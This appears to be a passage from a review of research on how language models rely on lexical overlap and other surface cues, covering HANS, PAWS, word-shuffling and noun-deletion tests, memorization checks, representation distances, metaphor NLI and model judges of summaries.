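No prompted HANS score seems to be available for the strongest models of late 2026. The recent figures are for small or fine-tuned models. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tuned a LLaMA model and a Qwen model on a small part of MNLI. The models then classified 39.2 and 45.1 percent of the non-entailed HANS pairs correctly. A training method that uses a written statement of the task's principle raised these figures to 47.5 and 50.3 percent. More recent models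 can therefore still make the error after fine-tuning on MNLI, but without their scores from before fine-tuning, it is unclear how much of the error the fine-tuning caused.

There is even less evidence about PAWS, since there seems to be no recent prompted score for a leading model on the English original. In 2024, Michail and colleagues prompted Llama 3 and other models on their collection of paraphrase tests, and none did well on every kind of paraphrase. In some cases, changing a verb to the passive was enough to make every version of the prompt fail. Such pairs share most of their words, so a model that relied on overlap would have accepted them, and these failures therefore have some other cause.

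### Shuffling and deleting words

Another way to find out what a score depends on is to corrupt the sentences and measure how much the score drops. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) found that NLI models give the same label to many reorderings of the words in a sentence pair. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found a similar result on the tasks in GLUE, a collection of language understanding tests that includes MNLI, MRPC and QQP.

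Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) deleted whole classes of words, such as nouns, from MNLI sentence pairs. BERT fine-tuned on ordinary MNLI scored 83.7 percent on intact pairs and 69.8 percent on pairs without nouns. When they fine-tuned it on pairs without nouns, it scored 80.7 percent on intact pairs, so it had learned most of what it needed to score well on MNLI from sentences that hardly made sense. Human readers found many of the altered pairs difficult or impossible to label.

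Talman and Chatzikyriakidis confirmed in 2026 with RoBERTa that the effect of shuffling words depends on the task. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, shuffling lowered RoBERTa's score from 58.8 to 1.7, where 0 is chance. On STS-B, which asks how similar two sentences are, RoBERTa's correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.90 to 0.85. Shuffling does not change lexical overlap, so it would not affect the score of a model that rated similarity by counting shared words. The STS-B result is consistent with RoBERTa working this way but does not prove it, because a shuffled sentence also keeps its topic.

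On MRPC, shuffling lowered RoBERTa's F1 from 88.1 to 75.2 percent, which is below the roughly 80 percent that a program gets by always answering "paraphrase". Scores on an altered benchmark should therefore be compared with the same baselines as scores on the original.

*Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) turns the shuffling test into a training method by teaching models to recognize reordered sentences as invalid. Models trained this way did substantially better on the non-entailed overlap and subsequence pairs in HANS, but their accuracy on the entailed overlap pairs fell. Part of the gain may therefore again come from answering "entailment" less often.

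### Eight language models without nouns

Nearly all of this work used fine-tuned models. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, published in November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the tests with eight large language models that they prompted but did not fine-tune. They ran four models with public weights themselves: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B, and two sizes of OLMo 3, whose pre-training text is also public. They used Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-4o and Grok 4.7 through a hosting service. Grok 4.7 always reasons before it answers, while the others answered directly.

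The models had different scores on intact text, so the study compares the share of above-chance performance that each one keeps:

R = 100 × (score on damaged text − chance) / (score on intact text − chance)

On MNLI, chance is 33.3 percent. Qwen3.8 scored 88.9 percent on intact pairs and 68.5 percent without nouns, so R is 35.2 / 55.6, or about 63 percent. An R of 100 percent means the damage did not change accuracy, and an R of 0 means it lowered accuracy to chance.

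This formula needs a correction to give sensible results, because prompted models often default to one answer when a sentence is damaged. Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to 96 percent of the MNLI pairs with nouns removed. Where a model's scores for each possible answer were available, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each answer's average score over all items from its score on the current item, then picked the highest. This removes a constant preference for one answer without using the correct labels. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22 percent of its MNLI performance by raw accuracy and 49 percent after the correction.

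They ran the same test on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models. The ANLI figures below are averages over its three rounds. RoBERTa, the fine-tuned model in the first row, is a different version on each dataset.

| System | MNLI, intact | R on MNLI without nouns | ANLI, intact | R on ANLI without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8% | 72 | 56.1% | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 61.6% | 19 |
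| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 51.4% | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 75.2% | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71.4% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 57.7% | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47 | 55.6% | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 63.6% | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8% | 43 | 77.9% | 38 |

Every system that answered directly kept 36 to 72 percent on MNLI but only 14 to 29 percent on ANLI. Both RoBERTa and the prompted models have this gap, which suggests that it comes from the datasets. The gap is about 50 points for RoBERTa and the two OLMo models, but only 13 points for Mistral Large 3. Size made little difference, since the two OLMo models kept almost the same share on MNLI. When the words were shuffled, the open-weight models kept 32 to 52 percent on MNLI, while the OLMo models were close to guessing on ANLI.

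Grok 4.7 kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. Its figures are less certain than the others because they come from the first 400 items of each task and are not corrected for answer preference. It is also the only reasoning model in the study, so the study cannot establish whether reasoning closes the gap in general.

### Looking for memorized items

MNLI is old and widely copied, so its robustness may come from models having seen its items. A model that has memorized a pair and its label might recognize the pair even without the nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used three indicators of exposure.

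They first hid one word in each item and asked Qwen3.8 to restore it. On the tasks with two sentences, it restored 43 to 70 percent of the words exactly, but the missing word often occurred in the other sentence, and the model could copy it from there. When they hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to between 23 and 35 percent, and no benchmark stood out. On MRPC, whose sentences share many words, it fell from 70.1 to 27.5 percent. Lexical overlap can therefore make a model look as if it had memorized a benchmark.

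The next indicator was the probability that a model assigns to the rarest tokens in an item, which tends to be higher for text it has seen. OLMo 3 32B's values were highest on the first two rounds of ANLI, but Qwen3.8's were not. Those rounds use passages from Wikipedia, so OLMo had probably seen the passages rather than the test items.

For OLMo, the researchers could also search the pre-training text, using the collection behind the previous version, OLMo 2. They found exact 13-word matches for 72 percent of the premises in ANLI's first round and 21 percent of MNLI's premises, but for only 1 to 4 percent of the long hypotheses in either dataset. If memorization caused the robustness, ANLI should have had an advantage over MNLI because more of its premises appeared in the text, but the opposite happened.

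They then compared the items whose premises they had found with the rest. Seven of the 80 comparisons across models, datasets and kinds of damage showed a reliable difference, some in each direction. About four would do so by chance. On average, models did no better on the items whose premises they had found.

A model that has seen a premise on Wikipedia has not necessarily seen the question or its answer, so this comparison is a weak test of memorized labels. The search found too few hypotheses for a proper test. It would also miss copies of a benchmark in a different format, and it does not cover the other models' training text. Given these checks, memorization is unlikely to be the main explanation, but the models may still have seen the items.

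### New items, with and without cues

The other possible explanation is that some cues remain after words are removed. Suppose the premise is "The committee approved the plan" and the hypothesis is "The committee never approved any plan". Without nouns, the hypothesis becomes "The never approved any", and "never" still suggests a contradiction. If only nouns and verbs remain, both sentences become "committee approved plan", so the cue is gone and the sentences overlap completely.

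To look for this effect in MNLI, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier on hypotheses alone. They called the 54.3 percent of pairs it labeled correctly easy and the rest hard. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy pairs than on hard ones when nouns were deleted, and 10.2 points less after shuffling. When only nouns and verbs remained, it lost more on the easy pairs. Qwen3.8 and the smaller OLMo showed the same pattern, but the hosted models mostly did not. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy pairs than on hard ones when nouns were deleted.

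The strongest evidence comes from 368 items that none of the models can have seen. The premises come from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Two other language models wrote hypotheses for most of them, some by following MNLI's instructions for crowd workers and imitating its examples, and others under instructions that ruled out the best-known hypothesis-only cues. Fourteen volunteers labeled the pairs without seeing the intended answers, and the study kept only pairs on which they agreed with the intended label. This left 168 pairs in MNLI's style, 148 without the cues, and 52 made of two versions of a Wikipedia sentence. A negation word appears in 39 percent of the contradictions in MNLI's style and in none of the cue-free ones.

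| Model | R without nouns: MNLI style | R without nouns: cue-free | R with only nouns and verbs: MNLI style | R with only nouns and verbs: cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
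| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | not run | not run |

When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the cue-free pairs. When function words were removed too, the seven models tested kept more on the cue-free pairs. Memorization cannot explain this reversal, because every item was new. Reliance on hypothesis-only cues would produce it, because most of those cues are negation and other function words.

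The sets are small, most pairs had only one annotator, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer than the others, and keeping only pairs whose labels matched the intended ones favors easy items. These weaknesses affect the exact percentages more than the direction of the difference, which was the same in every model.

The models scored between 93 and 98 percent on the intact cue-free pairs, so they can evidently draw these inferences without the usual hypothesis cues. The study did not remove lexical overlap, which could still have helped, but word overlap alone scores far lower on SNLI and MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that understanding a pair is sufficient but not necessary to do well on MNLI.

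Models can also be robust because of what they already know. BioASQ consists of yes/no questions about biomedical research, which models are supposed to answer from accompanying passages. The researchers found no useful cues in the questions, yet five models kept 64 to 89 percent of their above-chance performance without the passages. On MNLI, they kept 26 to 51 percent without the premise. Performance on BioASQ also barely changed when only nouns and verbs remained in the passages, so function-word cues were not the reason. The models probably already knew many of the answers.

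The study isolates hypothesis-only cues. It suggests overlap as a possible reason why the hosted models did not show the easy-pair effect on MNLI, but does not test this. It also covers none of the strongest models of late 2026, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other systems are mostly open-weight models. It is still unknown how those models would respond to missing nouns.

### Overlap inside the models

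*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, June 2026) directly measures how overlap affects the way language models represent sentences, without having the models label anything. The study turns each sentence into a list of numbers at every layer of a model and measures the distances between these lists.

Their test uses three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares most of the original's words but means something else. The three phrases about flights would make such a set, with the reversed journey as the distractor. The representations pass if

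distance(original, paraphrase) < the smaller of distance(original, distractor) and distance(paraphrase, distractor)

If the distances were random, they would pass about one time in three.

Rizwan and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, along with two sentence-embedding models. In all of them, wording influenced the distances between sentences at every layer. The distractor came too close less often in the later layers, but the problem never disappeared. Instruction tuning improved only the later layers.

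The two specialized models were nearly perfect on statements in which the distractor changed the name of a person or thing. They did much worse on image descriptions in which the distractor changed an attribute, such as a color, or the relation between two objects. The last kind of change resembles the swaps in HANS and PAWS.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier to recover each word from its representation. The classifier was least accurate in the middle layers, where distractors caused the most failures. So a representation can lose information about the exact words without capturing the meaning any better.

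These results apply most directly to programs that compare representations, such as search engines that look for documents close to a query. They do not show that the same models would give wrong answers to questions about the sentences. As with BERT on PAWS, a single list of numbers for a sentence can hide information that the model still has.

Rizwan and colleagues took human summaries of documents and had a language model write a competing text for each that was full of matching words but was not a summary. BERTScore, an automatic measure that compares texts using a model's representations, rated the competing text at least as high as the real summary in 64 percent of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability that a model assigns to a text, did so in 20 percent. Both measures are widely used but predate current language models, so the results are weaker evidence about the latest systems.

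The other example is model editing, which changes a stored fact by adjusting a model's weights. After such an edit, the model's top answer changed for 56.6 percent of unrelated questions worded like the edited one and for 49.3 percent of those worded differently. Overlap added 7.3 percentage points to a side effect that was already common without it.

### Overlap and metaphor

*Metaphor and Large Language Models* measures accuracy instead of representations. It tested seven prompted models on five NLI datasets that contain metaphors, then had another model rewrite the metaphorical sentences in literal language. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-72B, the best of the seven. Edit distance here counts changed characters, so a higher value means less overlap.

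| Dataset | Edit distance, original | Accuracy, original | Edit distance, rewritten | Accuracy, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 6.1 | 95.4% | 24.2 | 88.6% |
| IMPLI | 12.4 | 95.0% | 35.2 | 87.6% |
| FLUTE | 23.6 | 87.5% | 37.2 | 86.7% |
| Fig-QA | 27.3 | 85.2% | 36.3 | 80.6% |
| Meta4XNLI | 101.4 | 90.5% | 108.4 | 88.6% |

Accuracy was highest on the two datasets with the most overlap, and the rewriting lowered both overlap and accuracy on all five. The paper concludes that surface features affect the models more than metaphor does. Meta4XNLI fits this pattern less well, with by far the least overlap but the third-highest accuracy. Its sentences are about twice as long as those in the other datasets, which raises the edit distance regardless of wording.

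The rewriting is not a clean test of overlap either. In one pair, the premise said that a woman was Chanel's "muse" for seven years, and the rewritten version said that she worked as a model. The hypothesis that she was Chanel's muse no longer followed, but the pair kept its old label, so the study counted a reasonable answer as an error. Some other rewritten sentences still contained metaphors.

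High overlap also helped in a different way from the one HANS tests. One original premise was "And they felt it rising, rising", and the hypothesis replaced "it" with "the carpet". Qwen2.5 correctly rejected this entailment even though almost all the words were the same. After the rewriting, the premise described a sensation of something increasing in height, and the model wrongly accepted the same hypothesis. A rule that equates overlap with entailment would have wrongly accepted the original pair. The overlap may have made the one changed word easier to find.

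### Model judges of summaries

Overlap also plays a role when a language model judges texts. Developers often ask a model to choose the better of two summaries because this is cheaper than asking people. Fang, Liu and colleagues (*Blind to the Human Touch*, 2026) collected more than 94,000 judgments from nine models, with about 1 to 12 billion parameters, that chose between a human-written summary and a machine-written one. Both summaries were about 100 words long, to keep length from affecting the choice.

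Fang and colleagues showed each judge every pair of summaries in both orders. If the judge chose the same summary both times, they counted a preference. Otherwise, they counted a tie and recorded whether the judge favored the first or the last position. They measured overlap with the human summary by averaging four scores based on shared words and short phrases.

The judges rarely preferred the human summary at any level of overlap. All but the smallest model preferred the machine-written summary more often as the overlap between the two fell. When the summaries shared many phrases, the judges tended to choose by position. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, for example, preferred the machine-written summary less than a quarter of the time once the average score passed 0.5.

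This is almost the reverse of BERTScore's failure, where matching words raised a text's rating. It also differs from the overlap heuristic, since the judges were not deciding whether two texts mean the same thing. A likely explanation is that judges have little basis for choosing between two similar summaries, while a summary that departs from the human wording can show more of a machine style that the judges favor.

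Calling the preference a bias assumes that the machine-written summaries were no better than the human ones, and Fang and colleagues collected no human ratings to check this. The two ends of the overlap scale also contain different kinds of text. Ordinary machine summaries never scored above 0.55, so the researchers filled the upper range by asking models to rephrase the human summaries while keeping their long phrases. Because these were light rewrites of the human summaries, a judge had good reason not to prefer either version.
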